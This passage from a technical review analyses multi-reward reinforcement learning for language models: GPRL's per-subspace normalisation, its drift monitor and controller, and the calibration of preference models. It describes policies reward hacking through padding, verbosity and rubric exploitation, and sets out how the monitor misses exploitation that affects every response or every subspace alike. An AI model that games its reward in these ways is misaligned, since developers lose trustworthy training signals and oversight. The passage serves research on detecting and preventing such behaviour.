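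When Ichihara and colleagues fixed the reward in a similar Chinese task by penalising answers in the wrong language, the gap narrowed to 71.5% against 74.0%. On general instructions, where a quality reward conflicted with a length reward, normalising the rewards separately prevented one from dominating but left both scores close to where they started.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a different argument for the same step in *GDPO*. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first response gets 0 on both. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second succeeds on one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second succeeds on both. Their method then normalises the totals over the whole training batch, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger.

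In their experiments with software tools, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. On hard mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% with their method and 50.2% with GRPO. Before training, it had scored 55.4%, but most of its answers had exceeded the length limit.

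These results support GPRL only indirectly, because many of the rewards were pass-or-fail checks by a program. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a pass-or-fail reward in a group of four has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the responses differ. Dividing by it barely changes the balance between rewards. The General Preference Model's subspace scores are continuous, so their standard deviation can be tiny, and dividing by it can change the balance a great deal. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) provides some evidence from image generation, where it combined a learned, continuous score with a measure of faithfulness to the prompt. Both improved under separate normalisation, whereas training on either one alone lowered the other.

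### Less favourable comparisons

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, start from the opposite assumption, that a reward with little variance is probably noisy and should count for less. They multiply each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the division, and then rescale the total. The responses in a group therefore have the same order as under a simple weighted sum. They trained two models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. These are the average accuracies on five tests:

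| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.78% | 33.31% |
| Summed rewards | 38.99% | 46.26% |
| Separate normalisation | 38.75% | 45.42% |
| Separate normalisation, then batch normalisation (GDPO) | 13.41% | 14.69% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 47.49% |

The method of Liu, Dong and colleagues did worse than no training, although its answers almost always met the length limit. Separate normalisation alone scored within a point of summed rewards, so it probably did not cause the failure. The batch step, or how it was set up, is a likelier cause. GPRL does not have this step, but Liu, Dong and colleagues found that removing it sometimes prevented their own method from converging.

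*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the summed reward and changes only the number that divides it. The paper compares this method with GRPO and GDPO on programming, using seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. CorrGRPO had the highest average at all four sizes. In both comparisons, the best method left the order of responses within a group unchanged. Rebalancing the rewards may matter less than setting the overall size of the update, at least when a developer has already chosen reasonable weights.

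Equalising the rewards can also undo a deliberate difference in priority. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four failed attempts to train with variants of separate normalisation. It attributes the failure of one, which had five rewards, to dilution of the signal from correct answers, and concludes that the minor rewards should be given only when the answer is correct. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong. Normalisation gave these penalties as much influence as the main objectives.

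### Overlapping subspaces

Normalising each subspace's scores separately gives them the same spread, but an attribute can still count more than once if several subspaces measure it. If two of three equally weighted subspaces produced the same scores and the third was unrelated, the shared attribute would account for four-fifths of the variance in the total.

Olaleye and colleagues try to correct for such overlap by converting the normalised rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. With three or four rewards, their method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but slightly lower accuracy on new problems. The correction can also reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, the policy learns to lower the second if their correlation exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This reversal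 does not occur with two equally weighted rewards.

### Limiting the amplification of noise

A developer could protect attributes whose scores vary little by using a fixed scale for each reward instead of dividing by each group's own spread. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the policy from exploiting readability, with only slightly worse results than normalising within each group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group. In GPRL, a fixed scale would still scale up a subspace whose scores are small on every prompt, but it would not magnify tiny differences between nearly equal responses to a prompt. However, the right scale can differ between kinds of text.

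The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* proposes a minimum for the standard deviation, though its developers have tested this only on stored responses. With a minimum of 0.1, A would total 1.17 and B 0.64 in the worked example, so A would win again.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead estimates how much of the variance is noise, subtracts that part before normalising, and gives less weight to uncertain scores. Its method is for a single reward, but the same formula could apply to each subspace. If the averages in the example had errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, most of the variance in subspace 2 would be noise, and the totals would be 1.05 for A and 0.81 for B. To use this method, a developer would need an estimate of the error in each subspace, which the General Preference Model does not output.

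## Does a vector of scores prevent the exploitation of one attribute?

Umer and colleagues' results with GPRL show that a vector of scores is not enough to prevent reward hacking. They argue that GPRL resists it because a response that exploits one subspace scores lower in the others. But without an additional controller that adjusts the weights during training, the policy's win rate rose for two epochs (passes over the prompts) and then fell by eight points over the next three.

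### The single-attribute proposition

Take two responses from the same group. One of them, the exploit, has a higher advantage in subspace 1 and a lower one in every other subspace. Umer and colleagues prove that the exploit gets the lower total advantage if

λ₂ · (loss in subspace 2) + λ₃ · (loss in subspace 3) + … > λ₁ · (gain in subspace 1)

Here are a balanced response and two possible exploits, with every weight equal to 1:

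| Response | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Subspace 3 | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Exploit with larger losses | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Exploit with smaller losses | 1.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

Both exploits gain 1.7 in subspace 1. The first scores below the balanced response overall because it loses 1.8 in the other subspaces, while the second loses 1.5 there and scores above it.

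The proof subtracts one total from the other, so the condition is just the conclusion rearranged. The proof gives no reason to expect that real exploits lose more than they gain, and Umer and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. The proposition also leaves out exploits that raise the score in one subspace without lowering the others, which always raise the total.

Umer and colleagues point out that if a scalar reward ranks the exploit higher, GRPO will always favour it. But their comparison with GPRL assumes that only the scalar reward ranks the responses wrongly. A scalar reward that is a weighted sum of the same subspace scores can also rank the balanced response higher, whenever the weighted losses in those scores exceed the gain. When the condition fails, as in the last row, GPRL favours the exploit too.

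Any special protection must therefore come from normalising each subspace separately or from monitoring. Normalisation limits how much an exploit can gain, because two responses in a group of eight can differ by at most 4 in any one normalised subspace, however far apart their original scores are. With equal weights, a response that exploits one subspace cannot win if its losses in the others add up to more than 4. This limit is loose, since both exploits in the table are well within it.

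### The drift monitor and the controller

At each training step, the drift monitor takes the variance of the responses' average scores in each subspace and divides it by the total for all subspaces. It then compares these shares with the shares at the start of training:

drift = share₁(now) · log(share₁(now) / share₁(start)) + the same term for every other subspace

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. When drift exceeds a threshold, 0.20 by default, the controller makes two changes:

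- It multiplies each subspace weight by a factor that starts at 1. The factor is itself multiplied by √(share at the start / share now), and the controller then rescales all the factors so that they average 1.
- It multiplies β, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, by 1.5. This penalty starts at 0.01 and cannot exceed 0.20.

Suppose that subspace 1 has grown from 40% of the variance to 75%:

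| | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Subspace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share now | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to drift | 0.47 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| √(start / now) | 0.73 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| New factor | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.34 |

The drift is 0.26, so the controller raises β to 0.015. With the new factors, the exploit with smaller losses drops from 1.8 to 0.92 and the balanced response rises from 1.6 to 1.79, so training now favours the balanced response.

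Once drift falls to the threshold or below, each step moves the factors 1% of the way back to 1 and lowers β by 1% until it returns to 0.01. Eight consecutive steps above the threshold can raise β to its maximum, but lowering it back to 0.01 takes about 300 steps. Umer and colleagues do not prove that this feedback loop settles down, and they warn that poorly chosen settings could make the drift oscillate.

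The monitor measures the original scores, whereas the policy learns from the normalised ones. If the variance in subspace 1 grows, normalisation cancels that growth before the update. The controller therefore gives extra weight to subspaces whose share of the variance has shrunk, rather than restoring an equal balance. This can still help if a growing share is a sign of exploitation, as Umer and colleagues assume.

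That assumption is plausible early on, when only some responses in a group are padded. But if the policy learns to pad every response equally, verbosity will no longer vary within the group, and its share will fall. The controller would then raise the weight on verbosity. Each score compares a response only with the others in its group, so the monitor cannot detect a change that affects all eight alike.

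### Five epochs of training

Umer and colleagues trained the policy for five epochs with the controller on and off. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | on | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
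| 8 billion parameters | off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | on | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

By epoch 5, the controller adds 8.65 points with the larger preference model and 10.91 with the smaller one. The uncontrolled runs also used three subspaces and separate normalisation, so neither feature prevented the decline.

At epoch 2, however, the larger model's uncontrolled run scored higher than the controlled run, 55.92% against 53.96%. A developer who stopped it there would have finished less than a point from the controlled run's best result, well within the benchmark's margin of error. With the smaller model, the best controlled result was 2.5 points above the best uncontrolled one. The controller's main benefit seems to be that the developer does not need to know when to stop training.

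It is not certain that the uncontrolled runs declined because of reward hacking. To show that, Umer and colleagues would need to report that the preference model's scores kept rising while the win rate fell, and they do not report those scores. Verbosity, their main example of an exploited attribute, is an unlikely explanation. With the larger preference model, the average answer length in the uncontrolled run was 1,718 after one epoch and 1,742 after three. (The controlled run's answers became shorter, from 1,721 to 1,600.)

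The controller both raises β and reweights the subspaces, and the experiments also do not separate these effects. A larger β slows all changes to the policy, good and bad, so it might have prevented much of the decline without any reweighting. This is plausible enough to test because GPRL's advantages tend to be larger than GRPO's, which makes the initial penalty relatively weak. Running GPRL with a higher β and fixed subspace weights, and GRPO with the same β, could test this explanation.

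### Did drift cross the threshold?

Umer and colleagues tried several thresholds with the larger preference model and three epochs of training:

| Threshold | Win rate | Average length | Drift at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44 | 1,538 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21 | 1,571 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 (default) | 56.51 | 1,600 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62 | 1,684 | 0.08 |
| No controller | 52.84 | 1,742 | 0.11 |

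The lowest threshold does no better than no controller. Umer and colleagues suggest that this threshold interferes with legitimate learning, because a policy should sometimes concentrate on the qualities its prompts require.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the win rates. Without the controller, drift ended at 0.11, below the default threshold of 0.20. The controller does nothing until drift exceeds the threshold, so it would have made no difference if drift had stayed below 0.20 throughout. Yet the default setting beats the uncontrolled run by 3.67 points. Either drift rose above 0.20 earlier and fell back, or the gain is due to chance. Similarly, the threshold of 0.40 could have helped only if drift exceeded 0.40 at some point.

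The same question applies to the results at epoch 2. Drift in the uncontrolled run was only 0.04, but the two runs differed by almost two points. If the controller had not yet acted, two runs of the same procedure can differ by more than half of the gain at epoch 3.

Brief spikes in drift are possible, and the slow recovery would prolong their effects. But some spikes could be measurement noise, since each variance estimate comes from a small group of responses. With groups of two, drift ended at 0.09, three times as high as with groups of eight, and Umer and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates. They do not report how drift changed from step to step or when the controller acted, and their figure of drift over time only sketches the expected pattern. Those records, along with several repeated runs, would show how much of the gain comes from the controller.

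### What the monitor cannot detect

The shares can also change without exploitation. If the policy stops making factual errors, its responses will vary less in accuracy, and the shares of the other subspaces will rise.

With equal weights, the shares also depend on which of many equivalent splits training produced. In the earlier example of two responses, subspace 1 has 76% of the variance with the original embeddings (scores of 0.64 and −0.36) and 50% with the mixed ones (0.14 and 0.14). The same behaviour could therefore look like exploitation of one subspace in one training run and a balanced change in another.

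Exploitation that affects all the subspaces together is harder to catch. If the variance in every subspace quadruples, the shares stay the same and drift is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related result for panels of judges. Suppose three judges each give a response 8 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with all three judges overrating it by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality.

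Unlike judges, subspaces are supposed to measure different things, but an error they all share would be just as invisible. Such errors are likely because the subspaces come from one model trained on one dataset. Adding more scores hardly helps when their errors are strongly correlated. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.15 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.25.

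*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found this kind of failure in training. The reward combined several models' evaluations of a policy's answers to grade-school math problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement between evaluators can still reveal errors that they do not share. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained several preference models and compared their average prediction with labels from a synthetic oracle standing in for human judgement. The average was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons. Among the 10% of comparisons where the models disagreed most, it was wrong on 40.6%. A developer could similarly use several General Preference Models and send the comparisons on which they disagree most to people.

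A policy can also exploit qualities that none of the scores cover. Several studies have found this with rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the results. When a weak model checked the medical rubrics during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

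The better checker solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but judges without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline. Its policy gained five points on coverage but lost 28 on appropriateness, which the training criteria did not measure. That left appropriateness at less than half its original level. GPRL's monitor could miss such a decline because it tracks only the preference model's subspaces.

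Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judges. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In their four main training runs, the signal correlated with the stronger models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and it indicated when a policy trained with the weak checker had stopped improving. GPRL cannot use it directly, because its subspaces have no written criteria to put in a prompt.

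### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have replicated GPRL. In the closest outside test, Xia, Xu and Shi (*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with rubrics for chat and grouped the criteria into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. During ordinary training, the total rubric score kept rising while the conciseness score fell steadily. When they statistically removed the overlap between the dimensions, factual reliability and communication style declined too.

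They then compared three ways of combining the criteria. These are scores on Arena-Hard v2.0:

| Method | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all criteria | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Equal average of the five dimensions | 70.82 | 64.76 |
| Each dimension normalised, then averaged | 74.25 | 72.46 |

This supports GPRL's separate normalisation. Giving the dimensions equal weights without normalising them made the late results worse, and Xia and colleagues attribute this to the dimensions with widely spread scores, which dominated the average. Their method also rescales the final total, so larger updates cannot explain its lead, though they might explain GPRL's. The total rubric score rose about as fast as in ordinary training, which suggests the method did not simply slow the policy down.

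Normalisation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Between steps 400 and 600, average answer length still grew from 3,279 to 4,496, compared with 3,744 to 5,180 under the weighted sum. Xia and colleagues also trained the policy on a single score, Skywork-Reward-V2, and its late average of 77.08 was better than with the five balanced scores. The best result, 79.58, came from adding that score to the five dimensions after removing the overlap. The qualities the scores cover seem to matter at least as much as how training balances the scores.

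*What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts with separate normalisation, but they provide little evidence about whether the idea works, because one run was unstable and crashed and another ran out of memory.

Formenti and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a general preference model could be easier to exploit than an ordinary reward model. The general model may make larger errors, which give a policy more to exploit. Suppose a single score per response explains people's choices. A reward model can then combine evidence from every comparison that includes a given response, while a model that learns each pair separately cannot. For 100 responses with 100 judgements per pair, their formulas bound the largest error in any predicted probability at about 0.04 for the reward model and 0.25 for the pairwise model, with 95% confidence.

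The General Preference Model lies between these extremes. It computes every comparison from a few coordinates per response instead of learning each pair separately, so its disadvantage should be much smaller than in this example. The formulas also give only upper limits on the errors, so the actual errors could be closer together.

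## Are the scores calibrated?

A preference model can pick the right winner but give it far too high a probability of winning. A model is calibrated if its probabilities or scores agree with the judgements observed. For example, if a calibrated model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons, judges choose that response in about 700.

Researchers have measured the calibration of the single scores that ordinary reward models produce, but none of the studies in this section measures it for individual attributes or for the subspaces of a General Preference Model. Attribute and subspace scores can be miscalibrated even when the overall score is calibrated.

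### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups comparisons into bins by the model's stated probability, then takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of comparisons the response won. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (comparisons in bin / all comparisons) · |share won − average probability|

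Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons. The probability is always the one for the response that the model favours:

| Stated probability | Comparisons | Judges chose the favoured response | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.09. This model is overconfident in every bin. Doubling the temperature τ that divides its scores would lower the three probabilities to 53%, 63% and 81% and the ECE to 0.02. The model would still score the same responses higher, so its accuracy would stay at 62%.

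Each record in preference data lists the chosen response first, so any bin of predicted probabilities that the chosen response wins would have a 100% win rate by definition. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) avoids this by entering every pair in both orders, once as a win and once as a loss. The resulting ECE is the same as the ECE for only the response that the reward model favours in each pair.

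A bad reward model can have a low ECE. One that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback training data, the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086, but accuracy on held-out pairs also fell, to between 93 and 95% of its peak across four base models. Flipped labels pull the predictions towards 50%. If every judge prefers A, only 70% of the records favour A after the flipping. The original model was probably overconfident, and the noise happened to offset that.

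An attribute head predicts ratings, so it is calibrated if, for example, responses with a predicted helpfulness of 3.8 have an average helpfulness rating of 3.8. A subspace score is not a rating, so testing its calibration would require converting it to a probability, such as σ(λ_l s_l / τ), and comparing that with judges' answers to a question about one attribute, such as "Which response is more accurate?"

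### How errors in the parts can cancel

Take the earlier example of two responses whose subspaces can be mixed without changing the total. With weights of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the scores imply these probabilities that A wins:

| | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Probability | 99.8% | 2.7% | 94% |
| Mixed scores | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
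| Probability | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Suppose judges who consider only accuracy prefer A 99.8% of the time, and judges who consider only style prefer A 2.7% of the time. Then the original scores are right on both attributes, while the mixed score is 0.50 too low in subspace 1 and 0.50 too high in subspace 2. With equal weights, these errors cancel and both versions give the same total for every pair of responses, so they have the same ECE on any set of overall choices. Distinguishing them would require judgements about the separate attributes.

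*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for rankings of three items. All six orders are equally likely, but a model gives one order and its reverse a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. The model is wrong about every order, yet all three of its pairwise probabilities are correct. For example, the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is the sum over the three orders that rank item 1 higher, which is 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2.

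Errors on different comparisons in the same bin can also cancel out. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to its choices on 100 mathematics pairs and 100 safety pairs, and judges agree with it on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, the bin's gap is zero.

### A limit on the General Preference Model's probabilities

The scale of the scores can also prevent calibration. In the General Preference Model, every embedding has length 1 and the operator R does not change lengths. With weights of 1, the score is therefore a dot product of two vectors of length 1, which always lies between −1 and 1. If the probability is σ(s), then

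σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 ≤ P(A beats B) ≤ σ(1) ≈ 0.73

Umer and colleagues define the probability this way, with no temperature. Under their formula, a model with weights of 1 could never give a choice a probability above 73%. If judges agreed with its choices 95% of the time, its ECE would be at least 0.22. Its training loss on a pair could never fall below 0.31, even if it ranked the pair correctly by the largest possible margin.

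Dividing the score by a temperature removes the problem. To reach a probability p, the temperature can be at most

τ = 1 / log(p / (1 − p))

which is 0.34 for p = 95% and 0.22 for p = 99%. Zhang and colleagues include a temperature in their training loss, and their value of 0.1 allows probabilities from 0.005% to 99.995%.

The gate narrows this range further. In the released code, the weights add up to 1, and the total score can't exceed the largest weight. With three equal weights, the score stays between −0.33 and 0.33, which caps the probability at 97% with a temperature of 0.1 and at 58% without one. The probability can go higher only on prompts where the gate gives most of the weight to one subspace.

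Converting a score to a probability also requires the temperature used in training. With τ = 0.1, a score of 0.28 gives a probability of 94%, but the formula without a temperature would give 57%. This mistake wouldn't affect policy training in GPRL, because normalisation cancels any common scale factor.

### Why rescaling is not calibration

GPRL normalises the scores in each subspace separately, which Umer and colleagues describe as putting every signal "on a common unit-variance footing". This normalisation uses no human judgements, so it cannot make the scores agree with them.

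Normalisation can even move them further apart. In the earlier example of four responses, A beats B by 0.225 in subspace 1 and loses by 0.0375 in subspace 2. With a temperature of 0.1, these scores imply a 90% probability that judges would prefer A on the first quality and a 59% probability that they would prefer B on the second. After normalisation, A leads by 1.03 in subspace 1 and B leads by 2.35 in subspace 2. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the second quality now has more than twice the influence of the first, even though judges nearly all agree on the first and are closely divided on the second.

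Some researchers call rescaling of this kind "calibration". In *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a response's "calibrated reward" is the share of a reference policy's responses that the same reward model scores lower. This puts rewards for different prompts on a common scale from 0 to 1, and *InfAlign* reports that it reduces reward hacking. But if the reward model overrates padding, a padded answer might get 0.9 regardless of how people would rate it.

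Doubling every reward shows how the two meanings of "calibrated" differ. The Bradley–Terry probabilities would become much more extreme, and at most one set, from before or after the doubling, could match how often judges agree. The "calibrated reward" and GPRL's normalised scores would not change.

### Measurements on ordinary reward models

In 2022, Anthropic checked the calibration of its preference models by comparing their accuracy at each score difference with the accuracy the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out data. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

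Good calibration on average did not prevent confident mistakes about honesty. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model trained on the mixture was confidently wrong in three comparisons, each time preferring a sophisticated but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The human judgements also depend on who makes them, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who supplied the data only about 63% of the time.

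The 2026 study by Thies and colleagues covers the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each prompt, they turn the rewards of the four responses into probabilities of being the best one:

P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Their appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, presumably by mistake, since that version could give negative probabilities. They pool the predictions for all four positions, sort them into ten bins and compare them with how often each position holds the correct answer. They leave out the ties domain, where several answers are correct.

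Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. Thies and colleagues conclude that calibration measures something that accuracy doesn't. But part of the correlation may come from how ECE is calculated. If a model assigns nearly 100% probability to its top-scoring response and nearly 0% to the rest, its ECE is half its error rate, for example 0.10 at 80% accuracy and 0.15 at 70%. Ranking such confident models by ECE or by accuracy would give the same order.

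The study also reports how closely a model's overall ECE tracks its accuracy in each domain. The link was strongest for safety and for focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. These results don't measure calibration for each attribute, so they don't show that the reward models are best calibrated on safety. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more gradual in safety and focus, whereas in mathematics one small error can ruin an answer.

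In another experiment, Thies and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, using two small datasets of people's rankings of films and German political parties. The classifiers were well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when their probabilities were converted into one score per item. A General Preference Model does not reduce its probabilities to one score per response, so it might avoid some of this loss. However, it shares its parameters across all pairs, unlike the separate classifiers, so the result may not carry over.

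### Removing the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a trained reward model for response length. Their method needs only a set of scored responses and their lengths, with no new human judgements and no retraining. It treats the reward as a sum:

reward = corrected reward + bias(length)

To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve of reward against length, giving more weight to responses of similar length and less to outliers. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from its reward. Suppose a 300-character answer has a reward of 2.0, a 900-character answer has 2.6, and the curve is at 1.5 and 2.4 for those lengths. The corrected rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, so the shorter answer now has the higher reward.

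This correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised their RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, though a few models got worse, by about one point at most. Huang, Qiu and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to choose the pairs for Direct Preference Optimization. Compared with using the original rewards, this raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B.

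The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length on average. If longer answers are better on some prompts, the curve includes that quality and subtracting the curve removes it. The method also doesn't check any probability against judgements, so it removes a bias without calibrating the model in the sense of ECE. The same procedure worked for formatting, where correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases added 1.86 points. The procedure can't be used to correct for accuracy, because accuracy is part of the quality that the reward should measure.

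A developer could apply the procedure to each subspace of a General Preference Model by fitting a curve of each response's average subspace score against its length. The resulting subspace scores would depend little on length, whatever else they measured.

### Adjusting with Chatbot Arena ratings

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena in *CHARM* and found that reward models overrate the responses of certain language models. For example, responses from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes received higher rewards than responses from models that people rated much more highly.

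Chatbot Arena summarises its votes as an Elo rating for each language model, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

If the overrated model O is 100 points below a reference model R, it should win 36% of the time. Suppose the reward model instead gives O an 80% chance of winning on every prompt, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.39. Subtracting 1.96 from all of O's rewards would lower its win rate to 36%. Zhu and colleagues find this constant for 20,000 prompts, use the adjusted rewards to relabel which response wins each pair, and train the reward model further on the new labels.

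They tested the method on five reward models, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference. These are the results on RM-Bench for the most and the least biased of the five:

| Reward model | Version | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | original | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | further training, no adjustment | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | further training, adjusted | 73.9 | 71.5 |
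| BTRM-Qwen2 (7B) | original | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| BTRM-Qwen2 (7B) | further training, no adjustment | 58.5 | 65.8 |
| BTRM-Qwen2 (7B) | further training, adjusted | 60.2 | 66.0 |

For the Skywork model, nearly all the gain came from the adjustment, since further training on the unadjusted labels hardly changed the scores. The less biased model had little bias to correct. A policy trained with the adjusted Skywork model also gained 2.4 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check.

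This correction comes closer to calibration because it matches a predicted win rate to an observed one. But it matches only the average over all prompts, so the reward model could still overrate O on history questions and underrate it on programming. It also corrects for which model wrote a response rather than for a named attribute. Zhu and colleagues interpret the effect as an indirect correction for style, because the adjusted reward models were less sensitive to stylistic changes. Any preference for style among Chatbot Arena's voters would remain, since their votes set the target.

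### What a test of each subspace would need

Neither correction provides judgements about separate attributes. Robotics offers an example of how to collect them. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, showed people two situations and asked in which one the robot better respected a single feature, such as its distance from a laptop. People could also answer that there was no difference. The researchers then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to the answers for each feature. (Their "calibrated features" are features adjusted for context, and don't refer to the accuracy of probabilities.)

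Researchers could calculate an ECE for each subspace by asking the same kind of question about pairs of chatbot answers. At a stated probability of 70%, they would need about 340 comparisons before a gap of five percentage points exceeded two standard errors. Five bins between 50% and 100% would then need about 1,700 comparisons per attribute, or about 5,000 for three attributes. With only 100 comparisons per bin, even a perfectly calibrated subspace would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance.

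A developer could also use these answers to fit a separate temperature for each subspace. If judges could barely tell responses apart on an attribute, or if the subspace predicted their answers poorly, the fitted temperature would be high and the subspace would have little influence. GPRL's normalisation can instead increase the influence of such a subspace.

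## What happens on attributes the preference data does not supervise?

An attribute is unsupervised if the preference data gives no usable evidence about it, either because the compared responses do not vary in it or because it always varies together with another attribute. The reward model still scores responses that differ in such an attribute, and its scores can depend on it. A policy can learn to exploit that dependence.

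### Two features

Take a reward that adds up two features of an answer:

r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · detail

Suppose the chosen answer in a pair is ahead by Δ₁ in accuracy and by Δ₂ in detail. The margin is w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂, and each step of Bradley–Terry training changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − σ(margin)) · Δ₁ for w₁, and (1 − σ(margin)) · Δ₂ for w₂

Let the weights start at 0 and 0.10, and let 80% of judges pick whichever answer is one unit more accurate. If all the compared answers are equally detailed, Δ₂ is always zero and w₂ never changes. If the more accurate answer is always one unit more detailed as well, both weights receive the same correction at every step, so training determines only their sum:

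| | Detail never varies | Detail always varies with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy and detail | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Learned from the data | w₁ = 1.39 | w₁ + w₂ = 1.39 |
| Left at its starting value | w₂ = 0.10 | w₁ − w₂ = −0.10 |
| Final weights | 1.39 and 0.10 | 0.64 and 0.74 |

Both reward models fit their data as well as any model could, and new pairs from the same source would not reveal a problem.

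The problem appears when a policy trains on these rewards. With weights of 1.39 on accuracy and 0.10 on detail, 14 units of padding raise the reward about as much as one unit of accuracy, so the policy will pad its answers if padding is easy. A starting weight of −0.10 on detail would have made it strip out detail instead. With a weight of zero, the reward would not push detail either way, but the amount of detail could still change as a side effect of other changes.

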